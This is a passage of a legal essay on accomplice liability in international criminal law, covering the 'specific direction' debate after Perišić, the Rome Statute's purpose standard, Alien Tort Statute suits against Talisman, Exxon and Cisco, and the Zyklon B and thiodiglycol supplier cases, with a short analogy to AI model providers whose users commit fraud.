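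Judge Liu Daqun dissented. He called Perišić's conduct "a prime example" of aiding and abetting, and said he would have convicted Perišić even if specific direction were required. He has a good case on the facts. The majority asked whether the army as a whole was purely criminal, and hardly any large organisation is. If they had asked the same question about the units besieging Sarajevo, which the trial judges found had sniped at and shelled civilians for three years, they would have had a much harder time separating the war effort from the crimes.

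Under the majority's approach, commanders still cannot escape liability by "subcontracting the commission of criminal acts" to a force that looks independent but that they in fact control.

Three months later, a trial panel applied the new rule to Jovica Stanišić, the former head of Serbia's State Security Service, and his colleague Franko Simatović. It found that they had assisted units that committed crimes, but did not find that they had directed the assistance at those crimes, and acquitted both.

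### The rejections

Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, hoped to benefit next. The Special Court for Sierra Leone had convicted him in April 2012 of aiding and abetting war crimes and crimes against humanity by rebels there. He had sent them arms, ammunition and fighters and given them operational and moral support, often in exchange for diamonds. According to CRIN's *Charles Taylor aided and abetted Sierra Leone war crimes, Hague court finds*, the judges found that he had known since August 1997 that the rebels were murdering, raping and mutilating civilians, and had kept supplying them despite a regional arms embargo.

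Taylor's lawyers argued on appeal that he, like Perišić, had been far from the crimes and had not directed his help towards them. According to a filing on the Legal Tools database, the prosecutors replied that the *Perišić* judgment was wrong and that Taylor had specifically directed his help towards the crimes anyway. The appeal judges upheld his conviction and 50-year sentence on 26 September 2013 and said they were "not persuaded" by the ICTY.

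The judges had two main reasons, both set out in the extracts in Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator aided, abetted or otherwise assisted in the commission or attempt*. First, customary international law, the unwritten law based on the settled practice of states, requires a substantial effect and knowledge but not specific direction. The judges thought the substantial effect requirement was enough to protect the innocent. Second, a helper's distance from the killing proves little, because the helper may be in close contact with the people ordering it. They also found that terrorising civilians was part of the rebels' strategy, so anyone who helped carry it out helped with the crimes.

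The judges didn't think every supplier was guilty, though. "Merely providing the means to commit a crime is not sufficient," they wrote, and if the crime is an isolated act and the means are easy to replace, the supplier may not be connected closely enough to the crime.

The ICTY reversed its position on specific direction in *Šainović*, decided on 23 January 2014. One defendant, Vladimir Lazarević, had commanded the Yugoslav army corps in Kosovo while Serbian and Yugoslav forces drove out ethnic Albanians. He inspected his troops in the field, but the trial judges had not placed him at the scenes of the crimes, and the two sides disagreed about whether he was "remote". The panel reviewed the tribunal's earlier judgments, trials from after the Second World War, and national laws, and concluded that specific direction had never been part of customary law. According to an extract in *Specific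 direction*, an entry in the case-law database of the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT, the panel "unequivocally rejects" the approach in *Perišić*. Judge Liu, who had dissented in *Perišić* eleven months earlier, presided. Judge Tuzmukhamedov dissented this time because he thought Lazarević was not remote and the panel had no need to decide the point. Prosecutors then asked the tribunal to reconsider Perišić's acquittal, but the judges refused and it stands.

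A court had acquitted Stanišić and Simatović because their help was not aimed at the crimes. In December 2015, a third panel overturned the acquittals and ordered a retrial. Jens Ohlin, an American criminal law professor, was himself sceptical of specific direction, but in *Specific Direction Again*, a post on the blog Opinio Juris, he complained that the panel had spent one paragraph on its own analysis and given no reasons of substance. He thought the choice of judges had settled the result in advance. At the retrial in 2021, both men were convicted of aiding and abetting crimes in one Bosnian town and sentenced to 12 years. In May 2023, the appeal judges also held that the two men had shared the intent of a joint criminal enterprise to drive non-Serbs out of large areas, and raised the sentences to 15 years.

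### An act or a purpose?

The majority in *Perišić* held that specific direction was part of the act of helping, and that the required state of mind was still knowledge. Two judges in the majority, Theodor Meron and Carmel Agius, wrote separately that they would consider making specific direction part of the state of mind if they were defining the offence afresh. Judge Arlette Ramaroson voted to acquit but denied that specific direction was a separate element, reasoning that aiming an act at something is a matter of what the person has in mind. *Losing Direction*, a 2014 critique of the judgment by Coco and Gal, counts only one of the five judges as really holding the majority's stated view.

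One way to settle the question is to look for cases in which help may be specifically directed towards a crime although the helper's purpose isn't to bring it about. Suppose an armourer converts shells so that they are useful only against crowds of civilians. He does it because it is his job and doesn't want the crime to happen, but his help is tailored to it. Or suppose a dealer sells petrol to a gang that does nothing but burn villages, and cares only about the price. The *Perišić* majority said that if a recipient's sole purpose is crime, this suggests that the help is specifically directed towards its crimes. Learned Hand, who required an accomplice to want the venture to succeed, would have acquitted the dealer.

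Specific direction depends partly on facts outside the helper's mind, such as what the goods are suited to and whether the recipient does anything lawful. When those facts point to crime, the test resembles the German doctrine of neutral acts and requires little more than knowledge. They did not settle Perišić's case, because he sent ordinary munitions to an army with lawful operations. The judges then examined what he had said in council meetings and concluded that his actions "were intended to aid" the general war effort, which is a finding about purpose. When the recipient has both lawful and criminal activities, specific direction is in effect a purpose standard.

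Ohlin suggested that judges who wanted a narrower rule used the unusual label because the tribunal had held for years that knowledge was the required state of mind, so they had to put the restriction somewhere else.

### Helping an organisation that also does lawful things

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, defended the requirement in *Why the ICTY's "Specifically Directed" Requirement Is Justified* (Opinio Juris, June 2013). Under the tribunal's rule, an aider needs only knowledge to be liable. Heller argued that many organisations act both lawfully and unlawfully, and that the outsiders who deal with them usually know this. Without a further requirement, he wrote, these outsiders would be liable for any crime their help facilitated, even if they did not intend it and did everything they could to prevent it.

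Heller's example was the war in Syria. The British government was considering sending weapons to the rebels, and the CIA had already helped other countries ship them. Much of the rebels' fighting was lawful, but human rights investigators had documented war crimes by some groups, and officials knew this from the news. Heller opposed arming the rebels, but he didn't think helping a group should be illegal merely because it had committed some crimes. He concluded that the law needed specific direction as long as it required only knowledge.

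The argument is weakest where it moves from knowing about an organisation's crimes to being liable for them. As a reader objected under Heller's post, the tribunal required the helper to know that his own acts assisted the crime. If a British official vetted the rebels, tracked the rifles and had good reason to believe that the rifles had stayed with a disciplined unit, he would not know that he was assisting a crime. The prosecution would also have to show that the rifles had a substantial effect on a crime.

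Heller's worry is more serious if "knowledge" means less than it does in the Model Penal Code, as it sometimes does in these tribunals. Coco and Gal, who reject specific direction, say that the helper need not be certain, as long as he accepts the risk of one or more possible crimes and has enough information to realise that his help will contribute substantially in the ordinary course of events. Perišić's trial judges relied on a finding that he knew, after the crimes that preceded the attack on Srebrenica, that more would "probably" follow. On that understanding, the careful official is at some risk of liability, and so is anyone who supplies a large customer that behaves badly. Another reader pointed out that even the Red Cross saves an army resources when it treats the army's wounded.

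Other critics accepted the principle but rejected Perišić's acquittal. One reader replied that ethnic cleansing was "the whole point of the war" in Bosnia and Croatia, so the Serbian authorities had not given general aid to a war that carried a risk of some crimes. Heller deferred to him on the facts, agreed that the test is particularly unsatisfactory when an organisation is mainly engaged in crime, and said he had never meant to endorse its application to Perišić.

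Heller's support for specific direction was also conditional. He "wholeheartedly" agreed with Ohlin's proposal that the tribunals openly require purpose for aiding and abetting and create a lesser offence of knowing facilitation with a much lower sentence, much as New York did in 1967. Heller's main objection was that a knowledge standard alone makes people accomplices too easily, and specific direction was the remedy available at the time.

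### Poison gas and other goods with two uses

When newspapers reported that commanders would now escape liability unless they had "specifically directed" atrocities, Heller corrected them in Opinio Juris' *More Misdirection on Specific Direction*. He explained that the help must be aimed at the crime, but the helper need not order the crime or even communicate with the person who commits it. The legal scholar James Stewart replied in a comment that the journalists' confusion was understandable, because the phrase could not "mean anything intelligible" as a requirement about the act.

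Stewart then gave specific direction the most plausible meaning he could find, that it excuses anyone whose help had a lawful use as well as a criminal one. He tested this on the Zyklon B case of 1946, in which a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy of supplying the SS with poison gas that it used to murder prisoners. The camps also used the gas to kill insects, so on this reading both men would go free, even if they had wanted the prisoners to die. Stewart concluded that specific direction was an even stricter requirement than purpose, and called the result "patently absurd".

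Heller answered that Tesch would still have been guilty, because the SS was a declared criminal organisation and any help to it was enough. Coco and Gal object that the declaration served only the purposes of the Nuremberg tribunal. Timing is another problem, because the declaration came in the Nuremberg judgment, about seven months after Tesch's trial. A stronger reply might be that the SS units Tesch supplied were in fact running an extermination programme, whatever any court had declared.

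The *Perišić* majority answered more directly, in a footnote citing the Zyklon B case as an example of proof that went beyond the sale of a dual-use product, since the defendants had arranged for SS units to be trained in using the gas to kill people. The majority held only that dual-use help was insufficient "alone", and they allowed evidence of a supplier's state of mind to count as evidence of direction. A supplier who wanted the prisoners dead would therefore be convicted. But the test then avoids an absurd result by letting purpose decide the case, and Stewart could fairly reply that judges should state a purpose requirement openly if they are applying one.

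Coco and Gal raise the further difficulty that almost nothing is useful only for crime. A man who lends a gun to a violent friend just out of prison could say that the friend might need it for self-defence. The tribunal had rejected a similar excuse from Dragan Jokić, an officer who sent machinery to dig mass graves at Srebrenica and later argued that burying the dead protected public health. Because he knew what the graves were for, the judges treated his concern for hygiene as a motive, and therefore irrelevant.

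### Distance, rank and precedent

Few people defend the idea that remoteness changes the legal test. Prosecutors in *Šainović* observed that a remote helper may be more useful than a nearby one, and may know more, especially if he is a senior officer who receives reports from the whole front. Nobody could say in advance how far away a helper must be to count as remote. Coco and Gal add that the tribunal had already convicted, without separately analyzing direction, helpers who were absent from the crime scene. One was Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general who had allowed his troops and equipment to be used in the Srebrenica killings. In theory, he could have used the same troops for lawful fighting.

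Distance can still matter as evidence, because it is easier to infer what a defendant knew and intended if he was standing beside the gunmen. The majority would not have needed a special rule to make only this point.

Coco and Gal's last argument is that aiding and abetting should be easier to prove than perpetration because it is a lesser form of responsibility. Under *Perišić*, they say, a man who shares a criminal plan and contributes to it can be convicted as a perpetrator, but if the prosecution fails to prove the plan, he can't be convicted of aiding and abetting instead, however much he knew and however large his contribution. This is less paradoxical than it looks, because without proof of a shared plan the case usually rests on a large and knowing contribution, and whether that should be criminal is the point in dispute. The Model Penal Code leaves the same gap.

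Critics also said that the requirement had no basis in customary law. Heller replied in *The SCSL's Incoherent — and Selective — Analysis of Custom* (Opinio Juris, 2013) that custom is irrelevant to a rule that narrows liability. Convicting someone under a rule that did not exist when he acted would be unfair, but an unexpected restriction harms no defendant. He conceded that this doesn't settle whether courts should adopt the restriction, which depends on what makes a helper culpable. His point about fairness is sound, but the judges who ordered the retrial of Stanišić and Simatović held that their tribunal had to apply custom, which had never included specific direction. They therefore refused to treat *Perišić* as a milder law that could benefit the defendants.

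In *'Specific Direction' and the Fragmentation of International Jurisprudence on Aiding and Abetting* (2015), Janine Clark argues that *Perišić* departed from the tribunal's own case law and that *Taylor* and *Šainović* then went the other way, fragmenting the international rules on aiding and abetting. The confusion decided whether some defendants went to prison, but both lines of cases contributed to it, and it doesn't show which rule is better. The judgments have largely converged since then. Appeal judges in the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals went back to the substantial effect test in 2015, although the trial judges of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić still repeated the *Tadić* phrase in 2016, one paragraph before saying that it was not an element.

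### What the test would ask of a mass-market supplier

Specific direction could apply to a provider of AI models only by analogy, because the tribunals tried atrocities, not fraud, and have since dropped the requirement. The analogy is still useful because *Perišić* is the most detailed attempt by judges to say when general help becomes help with a crime. The exchange under Heller's post mentioned online businesses once, when a reader wondered whether investors in organisations with mixed activities, such as Megaupload and Liberty Reserve, could be accomplices. Megaupload stored both lawful and pirated files, and Liberty Reserve transferred money for both honest and criminal customers.

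The provider in case A, which knows only that some of its users write scam messages, would not be liable under *Perišić*. It gives everyone the same general help, most of which goes to lawful uses, and knowing about the scams does not show that it specifically directs its help toward them. It would probably not be liable under *Taylor* and *Šainović* either, because it knows of no particular fraud. The specific direction requirement would change the outcome only if a court treated awareness that a crime is probable as knowledge, and applied that standard to the provider's users as a whole.

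The specific direction test would not protect the provider in Case C, which advertises to card thieves, even though its model has many lawful uses. The advertisement shows that the provider aimed its help at the thieves, much as the training of SS units showed where the help was aimed in the Zyklon B case. On Stewart's strict reading, this provider would also escape liability, which is a good reason to reject that reading.

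In case B, the provider knowingly keeps serving one fraudster. A prosecutor would argue that this user is equivalent to a wholly criminal organisation, because he uses the account only for the fraud, and that a letter in a bank's name, unlike a mortar shell, has no lawful use. The provider would reply that it tailored nothing to him and gave him the same service as everyone else, just as the seconded officers received the same pay and housing as before. As under *Lauria*, much would depend on whether the court looked at the letters or at the service as a whole.

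Suppose instead that the account belongs to a debt-collection firm with two hundred employees, three of whom write the fraudulent letters. This is closer to Perišić's position, because the provider serves an organisation that is mostly honest. If the judges assessed the firm as a whole, as they did the Bosnian Serb army, the provider could know about the three employees, leave the account open and be acquitted. Under *Šainović*, the question would be whether the provider knew that its model was helping those three and whether the help had a substantial effect on the fraud, however much honest business the firm did.

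## Purpose in the Rome Statute and in American suits against companies

Judges introduced specific direction and other judges removed it, but the states that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC) wrote a restriction on helpers into its treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998. The ICC is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for atrocities. Under article 25(3)(c), a person is guilty if he assists in a crime, including by providing the means, "for the purpose of facilitating" it. This wording resembles Learned Hand's test, and an American appeals court later relied on it to reject a suit against an oil company that had worked alongside the Sudanese government.

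### Where the words came from

The draft that delegates took to Rome still contained both standards, "intent" and "knowledge", side by side in square brackets because the delegates had not chosen between them. David Scheffer, who led the American delegation, described the talks in *Brief of David J. Scheffer* (2010), which he filed with the U.S. Supreme Court. Some delegations wanted "intent", although in some countries that word covers a person who merely knows the likely consequence of his conduct. Others wanted "knowledge", which they took to be the standard of their own courts and of the Nuremberg judgments. The delegates settled on "purpose" because it was neither "intent" nor "knowledge".

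The phrase "for the purpose of facilitating" in Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute comes at least partly from the Model Penal Code, which requires a purpose of "promoting or facilitating" the offence. Van Sliedregt and Popova (2014), in *Interpreting "for the purpose of facilitating" in Article 25(3)(c)*, think the drafters did little more than copy the wording and did not mean to import the American case law. Summers, in an article on accomplice liability, finds the two texts so alike that their tests are "virtually indistinguishable".

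Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge for every crime in the Statute "unless otherwise provided", but it defines intent broadly. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it, or if he "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone who is sure that his actions will lead to a death therefore intends it, even if he regrets it. Much therefore depends on whether the word "purpose" in article 25 displaces this definition, and how much of it.

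### Three mechanics

Suppose a militia is about to use lorries to deport the people of a village. One mechanic repairs the lorries because he hates the villagers and wants them gone. Another has nothing against them but accepts the commander's offer of a good price to get the lorries ready for the deportation. A third services every vehicle in the district under an annual contract and keeps servicing the militia's lorries although he knows they will be used for the deportation.

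Some scholars believe that an accomplice must share the perpetrator's intention, so they would convict only the mechanic who hates the villagers. Scheffer would convict all of them. He thinks the phrase in article 25 makes only the obvious point that a helper deliberately does something that makes the crime easier. He judges the helper's attitude to the crime itself under article 30, which requires only awareness.

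The ICC distinguishes co-perpetrators from helpers mainly by control. A co-perpetrator can frustrate the crime by not doing his part. The mechanic who hates the villagers cannot, if the militia can easily find another mechanic. Scheffer's argument that a shared-intention rule would abolish the distinction, because a helper who shares the perpetrator's intention is really a co-perpetrator, is therefore unconvincing. His better argument is that atrocities need many participants, most of whom take part for money, status or their own survival. Van Sliedregt and Popova agree, and add that the ICC can give a minor helper a shorter sentence. It therefore needs a demanding mental test less than a legal system that punishes accomplices as severely as perpetrators.

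Van Sliedregt and Popova still reject Scheffer's reading because it makes "purpose" redundant, and the drafters could have left the phrase out if they had wanted article 30 to govern. But van Sliedregt and Popova then say that a helper's certain knowledge of his help's effect is enough to show purpose, since it is artificial to distinguish someone who goes ahead knowing what will follow from someone who intends it. Their position is therefore close to a knowledge standard.

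### What the Court's judges have decided

The ICC discussed purpose most fully in a case about bribing witnesses. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician on trial for war crimes and crimes against humanity, conspired with his lawyers to bribe and coach 14 defence witnesses. His financier, Fidèle Babala, wired $665 to one witness's wife the day before the witness testified. The International Criminal Court (2016) held that a helper must act "with the aim of facilitating" the offence, and that merely knowing his conduct will assist it is not enough. This higher standard applies only to the help. Article 30 still applies to the offence itself, so the helper must at least be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. He need not know exactly which offence the principal has in mind, as long as he knows its essential elements. The judges convicted Babala of aiding the bribery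 of two witnesses.

On this reading, the mechanic who took the commander's job is guilty because he set out to make the deportation possible, whatever he felt about it. The mechanic with the annual contract has a good defence, since he knows that his work helps but does not do it in order to help. The judges insisted on this difference because they had just decided that the help need not be substantial, and they relied on the purpose requirement to filter out people whose contributions were innocent.

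A second trial judgment, in July 2025, shows how much conduct can satisfy the purpose requirement. Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona had financed and supplied the Anti-Balaka, a militia that attacked Muslim civilians in the Central African Republic, and acted as its political front man. The judges convicted him only as an accessory and sentenced him to 12 years. They found that he gave his support for the purpose of facilitating the attack on the capital, Bangui. For the crimes that followed, they held that it was enough that he knew of the militia's violent anti-Muslim agenda, even if he did not want each crime, though Judge Kovács dissented.

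Ngaïssona's lawyers argued that some of his payments were closer to humanitarian aid than to financing a war. A German court might have asked whether these were neutral acts, but the ICC judges refused to add any such limit to the Statute's text. Heinze (2025), in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, objects that this could make marginal help criminal, and suggests requiring at least that the help increase the risk of the crime. He has a point about the payments, since a court that infers purpose from a general commitment to an armed group has less reason to look closely at each one. Under Article 30, the judges did not convict Ngaïssona of rape because he lacked "virtual certainty" that it would occur. Minguet (2025), in *The ICC's Handling of Sexual Violence in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona Case*, criticises this conclusion for overlooking how hard sexual violence is to prove.

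Article 25(3)(d) of the Statute sets a separate rule for crimes committed by groups. A person who intentionally contributes to such a crime is guilty if he knows that the group intends to commit it, even if he does not wish to further it. The ICC used this rule in 2014 to convict Germain Katanga, who had helped to arm a militia that massacred villagers in the Congo. A post on the blog Rethinking SLIC argues that people who write about the arms trade often overlook the rule and treat purpose as the only state of mind for complicity. The mechanic with the annual contract may escape liability under the rule on aiding but still be guilty under this one, because the militia is a group and he knows what it intends.

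### Talisman and Exxon

The ICC cannot try companies. Victims seeking compensation from a company often sued in the United States under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said that judges could recognise new claims under the statute, but only for breaches of international rules as definite and widely accepted as the eighteenth-century rule against piracy. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), virtually all the suits against companies accused them of aiding and abetting somebody else. Judges therefore had to decide what makes a helper liable under international law.

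Talisman Energy, a Canadian company, had a quarter share in an oil consortium in Sudan. Residents of the south alleged that government forces had killed and displaced civilians to clear the land around the oil fields. They said Talisman had helped by improving roads and airstrips, which the army also used, and by paying royalties that financed the army. In *Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy* (2009), the Second Circuit ruled for the company and held that the standard was "purpose rather than knowledge alone".

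The court reasoned that *Sosa* allowed only rules on which the world agreed. More than a hundred states had joined the Rome Statute, which required purpose, and the judges saw no comparable agreement on punishing helpers who only knew about the crimes. They found no evidence that Talisman wanted the attacks. They also worried that holding companies liable for ordinary business in a country whose abuses they knew about could let private plaintiffs in effect impose sanctions on that country.

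Scheffer wrote his brief to persuade the Supreme Court to review this decision, which it declined to do. He said that anyone at Rome who claimed to be writing customary law on aiding and abetting "would have been laughed out of the room". His account is good evidence of what the drafters intended, but it also helps the Second Circuit. If the delegations argued for years because some of them thought knowledge was too little, then a knowledge standard did not have the general acceptance that *Sosa* required. States that punish knowing helpers also punish purposeful ones, so they all agree on punishing purposeful help. The weak point in the court's reasoning is article 25(3)(d), in which the same states agreed to punish people who knowingly contribute to a crime committed by a group, such as an army that clears villages.

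The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, instead adopted a knowledge standard in *Doe v. Exxon Mobil* (2011), by two votes to one. Villagers in the Indonesian province of Aceh alleged that soldiers guarding Exxon's natural gas operations had murdered and tortured people. The majority treated the Rome Statute as a treaty that governs one court and expressly leaves other international law unchanged. For customary law, it looked to the Nuremberg trials and the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which had required knowledge. In the same year, the Fourth Circuit chose purpose in *Aziz v. Alcolac*, a suit against a chemical supplier.

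The D.C. Circuit vacated the *Exxon* ruling in 2013, after the Supreme Court held that the Alien Tort Statute did not reach wrongs committed wholly abroad. By then the acquittal of Momčilo Perišić had also cast doubt on the tribunal case law on which the ruling relied. The tribunals later abandoned specific direction and returned to the knowledge standard, so their case law gave the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, stronger support when it adopted that standard in *Doe v. Cisco Systems* (2023).

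### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The plaintiffs in *Cisco* were practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999. No court has tested their allegations, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor set out in her Supreme Court dissent. They said that the Party wanted a nationwide system, the Golden Shield, to find Falun Gong believers through their internet use, but that Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, competed for the work. Its internal files allegedly described believers as "viruses", and its Chinese brochures advertised its technology as useful in the campaign against them. The plaintiffs said that from 2001, engineers in San Jose designed tools that identified individual believers from patterns in their online activity, and that the police used the information to arrest people and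 to break them under torture. Cisco has denied customising its products for repression.

The Ninth Circuit found these allegations sufficient to show knowing participation. They might well have met a purpose standard too, because a company that tailors a product to find members of a banned religion, and advertises it for that use, looks more like the mechanic who takes the commander's job than the one with the annual contract.

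The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) on 23 June 2026 without reaching that issue. By six votes to three, it held that courts may not create new causes of action (legal grounds to sue) for violations of international norms under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that only Congress should create rights to sue, especially where a trial would require American judges to examine the conduct of foreign governments. The ruling leaves in place three claims recognised in the eighteenth century, for piracy, violations of safe conduct and offences against ambassadors. Torture is not among them, so plaintiffs cannot sue under the statute for the torture or for helping with it.

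One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against an individual who "subjects" another person to torture. By eight votes to one, the Court held that the Act does not cover aiding and abetting, because Congress did not mention it and a helper may be several steps removed from the torturer. Sotomayor disagreed, arguing that a company that equips a torture chamber has subjected people to torture in the ordinary sense of the word.

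The majority did not discuss whether a helper must know of the crime or want it, so *Cisco* is not a victory for the purpose standard. The split between *Talisman* and the Ninth Circuit remains unresolved, but it no longer matters under the Alien Tort Statute unless Congress creates new claims. Cisco had not disputed before the justices that international law makes aiders and abettors liable, and the Court did not find its alleged conduct lawful.

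### Which claims remain

An American technology company accused of helping a foreign government persecute people is now much safer from private suits in federal court. Plaintiffs had rarely won such cases before. Sotomayor cited a study that found 52 successes among 300 suits under the Alien Tort Statute up to 2022. Other cases ended in large settlements, and White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) suggests that these may now decrease.

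Companies and their executives can still be sued or prosecuted in other ways. Under the Torture Victim Protection Act, a victim could sue an executive who ordered torture, but not the company, because the Act applies only to human beings. Congress has expressly allowed suits against helpers under some other statutes, including the anti-terrorism law at issue in *Taamneh*. Prosecutors can still charge a company with aiding a federal crime under the standard set in *Rosemond*. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* predicts that victims will turn to state tort law and foreign law, as the *Exxon* plaintiffs already had. Their claims under the Alien Tort Statute failed, but their ordinary tort claims under Indonesian law survived for more than two decades, and Exxon settled them in 2023, shortly before trial.

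The three test cases also depend on these ordinary claims, because fraud was never a violation of the law of nations and its victims could not have used the Alien Tort Statute. The ICC's reading of purpose is still useful for case B, in which the provider knowingly keeps serving a fraudster. A provider that only leaves the account open resembles the mechanic with the annual contract, but one whose staff do something specific for the account looks more like the mechanic who took the commander's job. That specific help would already weaken the provider's position under *Rosemond*.

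## Chemical and arms suppliers who knew their customers

Suppliers seldom admit wanting a crime to happen, and most deny knowing about it. Courts that tried merchants for helping with atrocities had to rely on invoices, shipping routes and the testimony of bookkeepers and typists. They convicted some merchants and acquitted others, and whether a court required knowledge or purpose explains only part of the difference.

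### Zyklon B

Zyklon B was a prussic acid pesticide used during the war mainly to kill lice. Bruno Tesch owned the Hamburg firm that was its exclusive agent east of the river Elbe. His staff fumigated barracks and ships, and he taught soldiers and men of the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, how to use the gas. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), they were charged with supplying gas for killing prisoners "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". Prosecutors did not have to prove that any of them wanted the prisoners to die.

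The prosecution accepted that the gas had an ordinary use, so the trial depended on what the three men knew. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in 1942 he had found one of Tesch's travel reports in the firm's files. According to Sehm, it recorded that army leaders had told Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and that Tesch had suggested gassing people in a closed room, like vermin, and offered to train SS men to do it. Sehm said he made a note of this and burnt it the next day on a friend's advice. One stenographer remembered reading in a report that the gas could kill human beings. Another said that Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that this was already happening, and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it.

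Prosecutors also relied on how much gas the firm delivered. Auschwitz was its second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and they put deliveries to the camp in early 1944 at nearly two tons a month. Weinbacher's lawyer answered that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so the amount needed to murder a million people would not have stood out in the accounts. The judge advocate, a lawyer who advised the officers on the court, reminded them that the prosecution had asked why two competent businessmen were so sensitive about admitting they knew the size of the deliveries.

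No document or conversation linked Weinbacher to the killings. The prosecution argued that he must have known what Tesch knew, because he ran the firm for up to 200 days a year while Tesch travelled, could read everything in the files and earned a commission on the profits. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged. It acquitted Drosihn, who fumigated ships and inspected delousing chambers. The judge advocate had advised that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, he was not guilty, whatever he knew.

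The judge advocate thought the officers needed no direction on the law, and they gave no reasons. The case is good authority that a seller's knowledge can be enough, but because the officers gave no reasons, we don't know whether they believed Sehm about the offer of training. The *Perišić* majority later cited the training as a fact. A former camp orderly who had attended one of Tesch's courses testified that Tesch had not taught him the procedure he used to gas two hundred Russian prisoners.

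In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg refused to infer knowledge from similar evidence about quantities. The defendants were managers of IG Farben, Germany's largest chemical company. IG Farben owned a large share of Degesch, which controlled the Zyklon B business, and three of the managers sat on Degesch's supervisory committee. The judges accepted that Degesch had supplied large amounts to the SS and that the SS had used the gas for mass murder. They held that neither the amounts nor the destination proved that the managers knew about the murders, because any camp that crowds people together without proper sanitation needs a lot of such gas as insecticide. The tribunal convicted thirteen of the managers of plunder or slave labour, but none for supplying the gas.

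Both courts asked whether the defendants knew how their gas was being used. Prosecutors had the travel report and testimony from two stenographers against Tesch, but only the tonnage supplied and seats on a committee against the IG Farben managers. Weinbacher's position was uncomfortably close to the managers', except that he worked in the office where the orders came in.

### Two sellers of the same chemical

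Thiodiglycol is a solvent for dyeing textiles and making inks, and a precursor of mustard gas. Iraq used the gas against Iran and the Kurds of northern Iraq in the 1980s. Its attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands of civilians.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it to the Iraqi government through companies in several countries. Dutch appeal judges found that he supplied at least 1,116 tons between 1985 and early 1988 (quoted in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands*, European Court of Human Rights, 2010). After 1984 he was Iraq's only supplier of the chemical. In 2005, a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal judges raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Supreme Court took off six months because the proceedings had lasted so long.

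The appeal judges inferred van Anraat's state of mind from the circumstances. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, he knew that Iraq made mustard gas from his chemical, was fighting a long war and had already used the gas, so he was well aware that it would use more "in the ordinary course of events". The Rome Statute uses the same phrase to define intent. Dutch law required only conditional intent, but the findings would also support a conviction under a knowledge standard.

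Prosecutors had also charged van Anraat with complicity in genocide, which requires an aim to destroy a group. The trial judges acquitted him of this charge because, according to the International Crimes Database, the evidence did not prove he knew that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population. The appeal judges noted that some international tribunals require an accomplice to know of the perpetrator's genocidal aim, whereas under Dutch law it might be enough to accept a reasonable chance of it. Although van Anraat knew about the gas attacks, the evidence met neither test, so the judges did not choose between them.

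Van Anraat argued that he was only trading. The judges assumed that he had acted "exclusively in pursuit of large gains" and did not accept this as an excuse. They warned others in the arms and chemicals trade to show "increased vigilance", which sounds like a duty to make enquiries, but they convicted him for what he actually knew. He also argued that Dutch courts could not try him as an accessory to Saddam Hussein because Saddam had immunity as a head of state, but the Supreme Court dismissed his appeal. Liberties' *Dutch Businessman Must Pay Damages to Iraqi Victims of Mustard Gas* reports that a civil court later ordered him to pay damages to a number of victims.

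Alcolac, an American chemical manufacturer, sold thiodiglycol under the trade name Kromfax. Kurdish victims sued it in the United States, and the judges had to assume that their factual allegations were true. According to the allegations, as set out in the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Aziz v. Alcolac* (Diaz, 2011), Alcolac had known since 1982 that the chemical could be turned into mustard gas, and American officials had specifically warned it about export restrictions. In late 1987 it still filled a German company's order for 120 tons, about ten times larger than any previous order. That shipment ended up in Iran. At about the same time, Alcolac sold more than a million pounds (some 450 tonnes) to NuKraft, a new customer in Brooklyn that it knew to be a shell company. Alcolac also knew that NuKraft planned to order three to six million pounds a year and would send the goods to Europe and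 onward through a Swiss firm. Those shipments reached Iraq, which made them into mustard gas and used it on the Kurds.

Alcolac pleaded guilty in 1989 to an export offence over the German order. At the hearing, prosecutors also described a sale to NuKraft, but they never charged Alcolac over it.

The Dutch courts found that van Anraat was Iraq's only supplier by then. If so, he almost certainly handled the barrels that Alcolac sold to NuKraft. The courts sent him to prison, but the Kurdish victims could not get their claim against Alcolac to trial.

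One reason is that the Fourth Circuit followed the Second Circuit's ruling in *Talisman* and required purpose, since Judge Diaz gave the Rome Statute more weight than the judgments of the war crimes tribunals. The victims alleged in only one sentence that Alcolac had sold the chemical in order to help make weapons, and the court disregarded that sentence as a legal conclusion without supporting facts.

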